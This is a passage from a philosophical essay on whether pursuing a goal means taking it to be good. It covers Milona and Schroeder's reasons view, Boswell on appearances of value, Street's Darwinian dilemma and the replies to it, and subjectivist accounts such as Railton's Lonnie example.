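A baby reaching for a rattle and a dog digging for a bone both seem to want something, but neither seems to have the concept of something's being worth wanting. Velleman adds that children have to learn this concept, and he asks how anyone could teach it to them except by disciplining desires they already have. If that is the only way, a child's early desires can't consist of beliefs about what is desirable.

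Raz avoids the problem by restricting the thesis to intentions, and others restrict it to the desires of adults. The drawback is that a thirsty child's desire for water would then differ in kind from a thirsty adult's. Hawkins instead credits infants with "evaluative impressions", experiences in which a response such as grabbing an object feels as if it makes sense. An infant could have these without concepts, just as it can see a colour without a word or concept for it. The attitude version avoids the problem more simply, because it doesn't require anyone to have the concept of goodness in order to want something. But it is then hard to say why the dog's attitude counts as taking the bone to be good, and not just as going for it.

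A teleological approach starts with animals. It holds that actions count as aimed at the good because of the ends that belong to a creature's nature. Tenenbaum describes a version by Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin, who draw on Aristotle. Cats hunt mice by nature, so hunting mice is good for a cat, and a cat that hunts is pursuing its good. Human beings also pursue their good, but self-consciously, through some idea of what it is. On this view, a rational agent's capacity to act is a capacity to pursue what it *takes* to be good, and it is a special form of a capacity that all animals share.

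Boyle and Lavin's account explains why action and goodness should be connected, which the other versions mostly leave unexplained. But it changes the thesis when applied to cats. The guise of the good was supposed to concern how things seem to the agent, whereas Boyle and Lavin tell us that hunting is in fact good for the cat. They may be right that the cat is pursuing its good, but unless the cat is somehow conscious of that good, this does not show that it regards mice as worth chasing. For human beings, the original thesis remains, and it still faces the cases of the student, the despairing man and Satan.

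### Reasons in place of goodness

Most versions of the thesis assume that what a person wants is also what seems good to her. In *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, Milona and Schroeder drop this assumption and allow that a desire may come with an appearance about something systematically related to what the person wants. On their proposal, if someone wants a Coke and believes there are Cokes in the fridge, it seems to her that she has a reason to go to the fridge. This appearance concerns the means to getting a Coke, and it presents a reason rather than a good outcome.

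Their argument depends on what they call the Accuracy Constraint. It would be implausible to claim that the experiences people have when they look at squares are really about triangles, because then people with normal eyesight would be systematically wrong. When perception does go wrong, we can usually explain why. One common explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, is that in ordinary built surroundings, a line with the arrowheads that make it look longer really is longer. So an account of what desires present to us is plausible only if the desires of normal, well-functioning people are mostly accurate, or if we can explain their errors as illusions of this kind.

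Milona and Schroeder argue that goodness fails this test:

- Shelly and her rivals in an Olympic 400-metre final each want to win and want the others to lose. If each desire presents winning as good without qualification, most of them must be mistaken, since it can't be both good and not good that Shelly wins.
- Kunal wants a friend of a friend to get a promotion. If his desire presents this as good for him, it is probably mistaken, because other people's promotions rarely benefit him.
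- Jasmine and Jacqueline belong to the same community during a winter when food is short. Each wants her own family to have the food. These desires are not selfish, so "good for me" does not fit them, but they conflict, so "good without qualification" does not fit them both either.

None of these people has anything wrong with them, and there is no obvious illusion to blame. It is hard to see why desire would present a more complicated kind of goodness, one that weights each person's welfare by their closeness to the one who has the desire, because the weights would have to vary between people and over time.

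Reasons don't conflict in this way because each person's reasons favour her own actions. It appears to Shelly that she has a reason to run hard, and it appears to her rival that she has one too. Both appearances can be accurate. Milona and Schroeder compare this with a familiar puzzle in ethics. It seems wrong to kill one innocent person even to prevent two other killings, although two killings are a worse outcome than one. This looks paradoxical if killing is wrong because its outcome is bad, but less so if each person simply has a reason not to kill.

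The proposal handles competition very well, but it may not satisfy Williams. Orsi argues that people who take themselves to have a reason expect others to acknowledge it, and are committed to thinking that anyone in exactly the same circumstances would have it too. Shelly can probably accept both commitments, since she knows why her rivals are running. For someone with a passing whim, they look like another extra step. Orsi leaves open whether a defender could show that reasons carry no such commitments.

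### If the thesis is false

If Velleman is right about the man with the crockery, then "smashing the plates was worth doing" is false of him on the subjective reading, although he smashed them intentionally and for a reason. The subjective reading still makes sense, and many people's goals are still worth pursuing in that sense. But we can't establish this just by pointing out that someone pursued a goal. We would need other evidence, such as whether they would defend the goal, would be sorry to stop caring about it, or count it among the things that, in Williams's phrase, matter to them.

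Much of this holds even if the appearance version is true. The desire of Watson's squash player to hit his opponent seems to present hitting him as good, yet it would be misleading to say that the player regards this as worth doing. On the appearance version, pursuit shows at most that a goal seems good to the agent in some respect. It doesn't show whether the agent stands by that appearance, or whether the appearance gives him any evidence of the goal's value.

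Whether pursuing a goal means taking it to be good also affects who counts as mistaken. If smashing plates is worthless, the thesis implies that the despairing man is wrong about its value, because he must take it to be good. If Velleman is right, the man thinks it is worthless, and he is correct. If a rattle does not seem good in any way to an infant reaching for it, the infant has made no value judgement that could be correct or incorrect. The rattle may still be good for the infant, but something other than the infant's regard for it would have to make it so.

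## How an appearance of value can be tested against reasons

A judgement is a person's own view of a matter, and she normally drops it once she has good evidence against it. An appearance is only how things strike her, so it can persist despite the evidence. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after she has measured them and found them equal.

Appearances of value can persist in the same way. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, imagines a prisoner who desperately feels that turning a knob will set her free, although she knows that the door is locked. A judgement of value can also occur without the matching appearance. Boswell's example is a miser who judges that it would be charitable to give his employees bonuses, but the idea leaves him cold.

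So an appearance alone doesn't make anyone wrong about what is worth pursuing. The prisoner would be wrong only if she came to believe what she feels. But many goals begin when something seems good, and people need a way to tell which of these appearances to believe.

### Desire and emotion as perception

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie independently arrived at the theory that to desire something is to perceive it as good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In their view, seeing something as good is more like seeing that a man looks like Mikhail Gorbachev than like seeing white light. Seeing the resemblance involves many features at once, but it still isn't a belief, since the viewer may know that the man is someone else.

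Stampe separates desire from belief by asking what a person can consistently claim. She can claim to believe that something is good although it doesn't seem good to her, but she can't claim to want it although it doesn't seem good. Oddie finds a tension, though no incoherence, in believing that a course of action is best and having no desire to take it. He thinks the best explanation is that desires represent their objects as good. Neither argument would persuade Velleman, whose despairing man would claim to want something that doesn't seem good to him, which Stampe thinks nobody can consistently claim. Oddie's tension may also have a simpler source, since someone who doesn't want to do what she thinks best will probably fail to do it.

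Emotions fit the model at least as well. In Boswell's examples, fear presents approaching a growling dog as dangerous, and anger presents retaliation as payback. He also cites Mark Johnston's description of "affective collapse", in which a person's activity comes to resemble mere habit, even though she still believes abstractly that it is valuable. She has lost something that doesn't seem to be a belief.

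The model is attractive mainly because it might explain how people know what is worth doing. Milona and Schroeder call desire a perception because it resembles one in how it feels and in how it supports beliefs, not because they think anyone literally sees or hears a reason. If the resemblance is close enough, knowledge of reasons could rest on experience, as knowledge of trees and tables does.

The comparison between desire and perception fails in several ways. A tree causes the experience of seeing it, but next summer's holiday can't cause anyone to want it now. Animals are as much a problem here as they are for the guise of the good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, rats seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good.

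Two other differences cause more trouble for using desires as evidence. A ruler can settle whether the lines are equal, but no instrument measures worth, so we can check one appearance of value only against other views about value. We also ask people why they want things and call some of their desires foolish, whereas nobody needs a reason for seeing one line as longer. A person's desires may therefore reflect opinions she already holds. If she has believed for years that successful people own their homes, and a flat for sale now seems good to her, that appearance may add nothing to her earlier belief.

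### What an appearance of value presents

Testing an appearance of value requires knowing what it presents, and philosophers who connect desire with goodness give two accounts of this. On what Boswell calls the assertoric model, the appearance represents something as good and gives the person some licence to believe that it is. Seeing John Rawls in the doorway gives someone this sort of licence to believe that he is there, while imagining him there does not. Tenenbaum defends the attitudinal model, which is the attitude version of the guise of the good. On this model, goodness belongs to the attitude of wanting, as truth belongs to the attitude of believing, and need not be part of what the person represents.

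Boswell presents the attitudinal camp with a dilemma that starts with the true story of a man called Dave. One night Dave saw a car coming down a quiet street, and it struck him that he should kneel in front of it. He did, and the car stopped just short of him. About 25 years later he still couldn't say why he had done it. It had seemed to him that he should kneel, but he saw no point in it. Setiya makes a similar observation about a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. We are no less puzzled if someone explains that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee. But if she thinks that drinking it honours Sophocles, we can see what she is after, even if we find her idea of honour odd.

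Boswell concludes that an action makes sense to an agent only if she sees some particular kind of good in it. The attitudinal camp then has to explain how an attitude could present a particular kind of good, and he considers two ways of doing so:

- The attitude might present its object as having a specific value, as a craving presents a treat as tasty. But tastiness is a feature of the treat, so someone with the craving takes the treat to be tasty. The value is then part of what she represents, which is the assertoric view. Truth is different, because it is a feature of beliefs and statements and not of the taxes or fish that they are about.
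- The value might lie in the manner of desiring. Tenenbaum's example is Sue, who throws stones at Ms. S's boat out of envy. The envy explains her behaviour to us. But Sue may not know that she is envious, and may only think that Ms. S needs taking down a peg, so the envy doesn't give Sue herself any idea of the point. If Tenenbaum answers that only conscious envy counts, Boswell asks what being conscious of something could add except a further thing that she represents.

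The dilemma applies only to philosophers who use the guise of the good to explain why actions make sense to the people who perform them. Someone could keep the attitudinal model and give up that explanation. Boswell also allows that his opponents might develop a different notion of what a mental state represents. Still, his treatment of Sue is useful for testing appearances because it separates two things she could examine: her thought that Ms. S needs taking down a peg, which may be false, and the envy that makes this thought attractive.

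### The test on an everyday goal

Philosophers have discussed the parts of the test separately, and an invented case shows how they fit together. Nadia, who designs bridges, has begun to think it would be good to head her department.

1. *Name the feature that seems good.* "It just seems worth having" is too much like Dave's thought in the street to give her anything to check. On reflection, Nadia finds that she likes the idea of choosing which bridges the department bids for.
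2. *Check that the goal has this feature.* She asks the present head, who tells her that the directors choose most of the bids and leave him about one in three. If he had said "none", her mistake would have been like that of Williams's gin drinker, and this attraction of the job would have gone. One in three is less than she had imagined, but it is something.
3. *Ask whether the feature counts in favour.* A goal can really have a feature that is no reason to pursue it. Philip Clark, whom Boswell quotes, describes someone who spray-paints his left shoe so that it will weigh slightly more than the right. The paint does make the shoe heavier, but this seems pointless unless it serves some recognisable good, such as winning a game. Nadia thinks that the department chases showy bridges and neglects cheap ones that villages need. If she is right, her having a say would do some good. If she only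 wanted to be the one who decides, it would be less clear that she had found a reason.
4. *Check what produced the appearance.* The job began to attract Nadia on the day she heard that an old classmate had one like it. Envy doesn't show that the job is worthless, since people often envy things worth having. But it suggests that the job might have attracted her in any case. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, discusses a comparison of Sharon Street's between learning a fact about American presidents from a teacher and acquiring the same belief from a hypnotist. The belief could be true either way, but only the teacher can be expected to care whether it is.
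5. *Weigh the reasons on the other side.* As head, Nadia would have to stop designing bridges, which she loves, and work two evenings a week. These drawbacks don't show that she was wrong about the villages. They may still outweigh that reason, in which case the job is good in the respect that attracted her but not worth pursuing.

Only the second and third steps can show that the feature Nadia has in mind is no reason to want the job. In the fourth, she learns how far to rely on the attraction, and the fifth concerns everything else at stake. If she decides against the job, it may still seem attractive, just as the measured lines still look unequal, but that would not be a sign that she decided wrongly.

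### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose Nadia's uncle offers her £10,000 if she comes to admire a dull painting he owns. The money gives her a reason to try, perhaps by spending time with people who love the painter. But it doesn't make the painting admirable, and she would have the same reason however dull the painting was. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for admiration, because it favours having the attitude without showing that the attitude would be correct.

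A bribe to think well of a goal is also the wrong kind of reason for doing so. If the head of department earns £10,000 more than Nadia does, the salary is a good reason for her to want the job, because it is a feature of the job. But if her uncle pays her to regard the job as worthwhile, whether or not she ever gets it, the payment has no bearing on whether it is. Comfort can mislead people more subtly. A man may sleep better because he believes that his career has been worthwhile, but this is a benefit of the belief, which he would get even if the belief were false.

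Wrong kinds of reason also cause trouble for "fitting attitudes" accounts, a popular theory of value that Milona and Schroeder mention. These accounts analyse what is good in terms of reasons to desire it. Unless they exclude bribes, Nadia's uncle could make a dreary job good just by paying people to want it. The obvious way to exclude bribes is to count only reasons that show the job is worth wanting, but that relies on the idea the accounts were meant to explain.

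### How much an appearance counts as evidence

An appearance supports a claim about value only if it is likelier to occur when the value is present than when it is absent. Let *V* be the claim that a job is worth having, and *A* the fact that it seems so to Nadia. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability of *V* once she has the appearance:

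P(*V* given *A*) = P(*A* given *V*) × P(*V*) ÷ [P(*A* given *V*) × P(*V*) + P(*A* given not-*V*) × P(not-*V*)]

In an example with invented figures, Nadia thinks, before considering how the job strikes her, that it is as likely as not to be worth having, so P(*V*) is 0.5. Jobs that are worth having seem so to her with probability 0.8, and jobs that are not worth having seem so with probability 0.2. Since this job seems worth having, the probability that it is rises from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

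If any job like her classmate's would attract her with probability 0.8, whether or not it was worth having, the calculation becomes 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4). This gives 0.5, the same as the starting probability, so she has learned nothing from the attraction. The table adds two more cases with the same starting probability.

| Chance that the job seems good if it is worth having | Chance that it seems good if it is not | Probability that it is worth having, given that it seems good |
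|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The third row shows that only the ratio between the two rates matters. Someone who is rarely attracted to jobs can learn as much from an attraction as someone who is often attracted to them. In the last row, the job's seeming good is evidence against it, as it might be for someone with consistently bad taste in jobs. The second row shows why a bad source doesn't refute an appearance. Discovering the envy returns Nadia to the view she had of the job before it seemed good, and she keeps any other grounds she had for wanting it.

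To estimate the rates in the formula, Nadia would need a record of which jobs had been worth having, and she could compile it only by relying on other judgements about worth. The rates are even harder to interpret for basic values. If pain is bad, it is presumably bad in all possible circumstances, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask how often pain would seem bad if it weren't.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

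Envy casts doubt on only some of Nadia's desires. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that all appearances of value have a source that ought to worry people who hold a certain view about value. By "realism" she means the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, a category in which she includes desires as well as judgements. This is a claim of attitude-independence, and it is stronger than realism as Wallace and Kiesewetter define it. Her argument runs as follows:

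1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. Realists must say either that this influence bears no relation to the independent truths about value or that it bears some relation to them.
3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, unless we have been astonishingly lucky.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
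5. This is a poor scientific explanation of why people make the judgements they do.
6. So realism leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science.

Street supports the first premise by pointing to judgements that people make in almost every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. A creature with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants. She thinks selection acted on older, simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these influenced people's judgements, which are not themselves inherited. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for. Street admits that this account is speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on its being roughly right.

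Street illustrates the third premise with a boat that sets out for Bermuda and goes wherever the wind and tides take it. It might land there, but only by chance. A realist may reply that people also steer, because they reflect on the values that evolution gave them and reject some of them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she argues that we assess each value in the light of others. If selection has distorted them all, the values we use to make the assessment are distorted too.

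The fifth premise depends on a comparison between two explanations. On the "tracking account", our ancestors did better because they could grasp truths about value. On the "adaptive link account", they did better because their values made them respond usefully to their circumstances, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should look after their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. Street prefers this account because it doesn't need independent truths about value, and because it is clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal survive because these things can kill it, but an irreducible truth about value can't. The adaptive link account also explains more, including why nobody treats the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it, and why people tend to favour their own group even when, on reflection,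 many of them think this is wrong.

If the adaptive link account is correct, the two rates in the formula are equal. Looking after children would have seemed good to people whether or not it was good independently of their attitudes. Street responds by giving up realism rather than concluding that nothing is worth pursuing, because if value depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that our attitudes match it.

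Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. The fifth premise is also less of a problem for value naturalists, who identify facts about value with certain natural facts, since creatures can plainly evolve to notice natural facts. Street answers that this only postpones the problem, because realists of this kind also hold that our attitudes do not determine which natural facts are facts about value.

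### Third-factor replies

Most realists who reply to Street accept that selection did not track value. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that realists have to explain the correlation between our beliefs about value and the independent truths. He proposes that a third factor explains both, so neither has to explain the other. He assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, and if survival is good, many of the things those beliefs recommend are good too, so the beliefs match the truths even though selection never responded to the truths.

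Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, bases a similar reply on pleasure and pain. Individuals who took pleasure in nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more offspring. Their descendants inherited these pleasures and came to value what gave them pleasure. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then people tend to value things that really are good for them. On this account, selection made these things good by making them pleasant, so they didn't need to be good already.

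Skarsaune argues that realists are safe whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is, evolution has pushed our beliefs towards the truth in this large area. If it isn't, many or most of our beliefs about value are false, including the belief that it is better to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic than without one. Realists can accept that consequence without any objection to their view, because in this case it is true.

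The mechanism covers only part of what people value. Street would point to our tendencies to repay favours and injuries, to admire altruism and to favour our own group. Skarsaune answers that these have a weaker hold on us. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche and some of his followers reject the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject treating outsiders worse. He admits that this part of his case is less conclusive, because it depends partly on how strong the various evolutionary influences have been.

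Street foresaw a reply based on pain and argued that realists can't use it. If a sensation could be a pain even when the sufferer didn't unreflectively take it to count in favour of making it stop, then creatures could naturally enjoy pain and seek it out, which is hard to believe. If a pain must involve this reaction, its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. Skarsaune objects that Street fails to distinguish between disliking a sensation, feeling a push to avoid it, taking it to be a reason to act and taking it to be bad. Pain can't require the last two, because they require concepts and animals without concepts can feel pain. It may well require dislike, but he points out that Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, both leading realists, never said that the badness of pain was independent of our likes and dislikes.

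He may be right about Nagel and Parfit, but his own definition of realism requires only that value be independent of what people believe or judge, which is closer to correctness than to attitude-independence. A realist who wants attitude-independence could say that a sufferer's dislike makes a sensation painful, while the principle that pain is bad doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street would then ask how we know that principle.

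### The charge of begging the question

Street objects that replies of this kind assume what is in dispute. Her argument casts doubt on all our evaluative judgements, so a realist can't answer it by relying on the judgement that survival is good. Vavova quotes her as calling such replies "trivially question-begging" and agrees that they seem fishy. They resemble the reasoning of a dogmatist who dismisses all evidence against his opinion as misleading on the grounds that he knows he is right.

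The dispute also arises when debunkers, those who argue as Street does, put their case in terms of probability. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* discusses a version in which they say that our moral beliefs are unlikely to be reliable, given our evolutionary past and assuming realism is true. Enoch can reply that our moral beliefs are fairly likely to be reliable if we also assume that survival is good. Both estimates may be correct, in which case the two sides disagree only about whether anyone is entitled to that further assumption.

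Vavova answers that Street demands too much by requiring a reason for trusting our evaluative judgements that doesn't depend on any of them. Sense perception can't meet that standard either. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have nothing left to test them with. We would also have to set aside the theory of evolution, which Street's argument depends on. If beliefs are rational only when we have independent support for them, hardly any belief is rational, and this would follow without any appeal to evolution.

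A less ambitious debunker could offer positive evidence that our values are mistaken, without demanding independent support for them. But it is hard to see what that evidence would be. Sailors bound for Bermuda can tell that the tide has carried them off course because they know where the island is. To show that selection has led our values away from the truth, Street would need some idea of what that truth is, and she has told us not to rely on our opinions about it.

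*Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* argues that debunkers must themselves assume controversial positions in metaphysics or epistemology, so they either beg the question against the realist or fail to provide an argument that can stand alone. Another common response is that Street's argument would also count against realism about reasons for belief, as set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a course on epistemic normativity. Many people find it much harder to accept that their attitudes determine what the evidence supports than that their attitudes determine what they have reason to do.

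Street has a partial answer to the comparison with perception. By trusting our senses, we can learn why they are fairly reliable, since animals that failed to notice fires and predators tended to die. We don't automatically get a similar explanation when we trust our appearances of value. Enoch and Skarsaune supply one, but only by adding a claim about what is good. Their replies show that realists can give a consistent account in which our values are mostly right, but they don't give an independent reason to believe it, and if Vavova is right, it is unreasonable to ask for one.

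### Whether the test can end

Nadia's test raises the same problem on a smaller scale. At the third step, she accepted that helping villages counts in favour of the job. If asked why, she can say that the villagers need safe crossings, and if asked why that matters, that people may drown without them. She accepts each new reason because it seems to her to be one. She either keeps giving reasons forever, returns to one she has already given, or stops at one for which she has no further reason.

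Coherence theorists think the reasons can support one another. On this view, Nadia's belief about the villages is justified because it fits with her other beliefs about need, danger and fairness, and with the facts about rivers. Street describes reflective equilibrium in roughly this way, as testing our evaluative judgements for consistency with one another and with our judgements about the non-evaluative facts. She thinks there is now wide agreement that we have no other way to proceed in ethics. The test can be demanding. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve less help may find that he can't square this with what he thinks about his own grandparents, who were immigrants.

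Many sets of values are coherent, so a consistent miser and a consistent philanthropist could both pass the test. In later work that Vavova discusses, Street argues against realists that if there are infinitely many coherent systems of values and only one is correct, it would be a striking coincidence if it were ours. Vavova replies that the same is true of beliefs in general, since a stable and coherent set of beliefs about anything could be mistaken. That is fair, but it only shows that coherence alone is not enough in other fields either.

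Foundationalists hold that some appearances justify belief without further reasons, as long as nothing counts against them. Vavova mentions Parfit's claim that some moral beliefs have an intrinsic credibility. The belief that one's own severe pain is bad is probably the best candidate. Saying "pain is bad because it's bad" would be circular, but a point Boswell makes about belief in general suggests a better answer. "It seems true to me" can be a reason to believe something, whereas "it is true" cannot, because the seeming is a different state from the belief. The assertoric model of desire helps here because, on that model, appearances of value can support beliefs as perceptions do.

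Foundationalists have to explain which appearances deserve this trust. Favouring one's own group can seem as immediately right as avoiding pain, and the knob seemed to the prisoner to offer freedom. The natural solution is to let every appearance count for something, then give up those that have suspicious sources or conflict with better-supported ones. Coherence theorists recommend much the same procedure. But they seem to need the foundationalist assumption that an appearance counts for something on its own, because otherwise it is hard to see why agreement among many appearances should count for anything.

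On either view, then, Nadia can reasonably stop at the thought that drowning is bad. She has no deeper reason to offer, but nothing counts against the thought, and it fits with nearly everything else she values. For a realist, though, this coherence is at most evidence about what is worth pursuing, and it could mislead her even if she reflected perfectly. On the kind of view Street prefers, what is worth pursuing for Nadia depends on what she would value after such reflection, so her considered values could not all be mistaken in this way.

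## What makes a goal correct to pursue

Suppose Nadia makes a mistake by turning down a job. She may have overlooked something about it that she would have cared about if she had noticed it. Some philosophers think that every mistake about what is worth pursuing is ultimately of this kind, because nothing is worth pursuing for a person unless it connects with what she cares about. Others think that Nadia could know everything relevant, have perfectly consistent values and still care about the wrong things. These accounts differ most clearly in what they imply about people whose goals seem mistaken.

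### Starting from what people want

The simplest version of subjectivism holds that a person's actual desires make things worth pursuing for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that this is a claim about explanation. If people were just good at noticing what benefits them, their desires would also tend to match their good. Subjectivists make the stronger claim that something is good for a person because she wants it.

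Even the simplest version allows for mistakes about means, like the one Williams's gin drinker makes. Other mistakes are harder to explain this way. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else would love pineapple if he tasted it, but he has no desire to try it. If only actual desires counted, the marriage would be good for her and the pineapple would not be good for him.

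Donald Hubin keeps to actual desires but counts only those for things people want for their own sake. On his approach, the woman's disappointment after the wedding would suggest that she never wanted this marriage for its own sake. She wanted a happy life, say, and the marriage was a poor means to it. Sobel grants that this makes the appeal to actual desires much easier to accept. But some people seem to want the wrong thing for its own sake. A singer might want fame in this way for years and then find it hollow. Many subjectivists therefore appeal to the desires a person would have if she understood her options better.

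### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a much-discussed example. Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

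Railton defines what is good for Lonnie with the help of an imaginary adviser:

1. Take Lonnie as he is, with his body, tastes, history and circumstances.
2. Imagine that he acquires complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and makes no errors in reasoning about means. Railton calls the result Lonnie-Plus.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place.
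4. If the answer is clear fluids, Lonnie has an "objective interest" in clear fluids, and they are good for him.

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because becoming so well informed may have changed his own wants. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, since he already has all of it, but he may well want Lonnie to get some. He also takes into account exactly how unpleasant Lonnie would find it to drink clear liquids. Roughly, then, a person's good is what he would want himself to seek "if he knew what he were doing".

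Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Each did what he wanted, so wants alone can't explain the difference. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants were closer to his interests. Convincing Lonnie that he needed milk would not have helped him.

Lonnie can also learn from experience without understanding what he has learned. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then sees a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, and drinks several bottles. The next morning he feels much better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks people's wants often move closer to their interests in this way, but he admits that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

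Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes and the drinks he can get, and not because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are good for him. Railton compares these facts with the physical facts about a sample of uranium. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might be one-fifth confident that the sample will decay at a certain rate, but that confidence only reflects a probability set by the laws of physics.

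### Why consult an ideal self?

Most subjectivists make the bolder claim that a person's informed concerns determine the value of her options, as Sobel (2007) puts it in *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality*. On this view, her options have no prior value for those concerns to track.

David Enoch thinks that this leaves subjectivists with no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel quotes his comparison with a watch. It makes sense to check that a watch has a working battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would never be wrong, and the battery wouldn't need replacing. Likewise, if Lonnie's desires make things good for him, it is hard to see why his desire for milk needs correcting. Correcting it makes sense if what is good for him doesn't depend on his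 desires, but then subjectivism is false.

Enoch accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that appealing to informed desires gives the right verdicts about cases like Lonnie's. He replies that philosophers could in principle construct many theories with the same verdicts, so they need a further reason to choose this one. Subjectivists might say that they are following ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether they want something often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is a value to discover. He concedes that his objection fails against subjectivists who want to revise ordinary thinking about value rather than describe it. This is a large concession, because several leading subjectivists present their theories as revisions of this kind.

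Sobel's own reply begins with an example about ice cream. A researcher testing which flavour someone likes best might make sure that he is equally hungry each time, vary the order of the flavours and check that no toothpaste is affecting the taste. She can do this without any idea which flavour he will prefer, and without assuming that one flavour is better regardless of what he likes. The taster has to get right what each flavour is like, not how good it is.

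Sobel thinks that information plays the same part in larger choices. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart pictures a marriage quite unlike the one she would have, so in a sense she does not want the real one. If what people want is what matters, it is reasonable to give more weight to their desires for things as they are than to their desires for things as they wrongly imagine them.

Enoch also argues that the motives for subjectivism favour actual desires over idealised ones. Railton, for instance, wanted a person's good to engage her, and Enoch thinks this must mean the person as she actually is. Sobel answers that butter pecan ice cream can suit someone who has never tried it, and that nobody refuses to ask locals about restaurants for fear of acquiring alien desires. He adds that people often feel alienated from desires they actually have. Enoch rejects this answer in *Idealizing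 Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve. In his view, subjectivism requires some idealisation of people's attitudes, though not the usual sort.

Sobel's answer works well for the bride, because information would correct her idea of what she wants. But information can also change a desire without correcting anything. A man who vividly imagines what will happen to his dinner in his stomach may lose his appetite, though he was never wrong about how the dinner would taste. A subjectivist could say that his new aversion is more authoritative than his old hunger because he now sees the meal as it really is, but he probably hadn't misunderstood anything that matters about eating it.

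This example raises a wider problem, which Sobel discusses in his 2007 paper. Subjectivists have said a lot about what the ideal self must know but very little about how he should use that knowledge. They can't rule out a way of thinking because of the ends it leads to, since they hold that no end is so crazy that nobody could have a reason to pursue it. If someone's ideal self concludes that he should spend his life counting blades of grass, subjectivists can't cite this as proof that the ideal self reasoned badly. Sobel tentatively concludes that the problem is not fatal. He points out that it is hard to find a clear example of someone who uses good information badly without also getting some fact wrong. The man at dinner may be one, but a committed subjectivist could accept the verdict.

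Railton answers Enoch more directly. He thinks Lonnie-Plus only reports facts that were true of Lonnie anyway, so consulting him is like replacing the battery in a watch. But Railton still has to explain why these facts, and not others about Lonnie, make up Lonnie's good. The obvious explanation is that these are the facts that would lead a fully informed Lonnie to want clear fluids, but Enoch could then ask why full information should matter.

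### Whether anyone could know enough

Sobel's defence of idealisation depends on what Henry Sidgwick called a perfect forecast, which includes knowing what each option would feel like. Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb have doubted that one person could have such a forecast of every life open to her. Sobel, once a critic himself, gives the example of first kisses. To know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, a woman's ideal self would apparently have to experience all of them, but after one kiss she could no longer experience another as her first.

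The same difficulty arises for more important choices. An eighteen-year-old girl, for example, might enter a convent or become a war reporter. If her adviser remembers twenty years of war reporting, the adviser can't also know what the convent is like for someone who has never left home. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but then she would never have both in mind to compare.

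Railton hoped to build up full information gradually. We can often predict how learning one fact would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of such changes might take us to Lonnie-Plus. But Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, a condition he calls "a big 'if'". Experiences such as a first kiss suggest that the order does matter.

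Subjectivists can respond by idealizing the agent less. As Sobel notes, David Lewis required only that the ideal self have accurate powers of imagination, and Williams only that the agent have no false beliefs. Lonnie needs only a few facts about milk and dehydration to see his mistake. The girl of eighteen needs far more, and perhaps neither life would be better for her. Subjectivists could accept that result, because Railton already allows that an adviser may find several sets of wants equally good.

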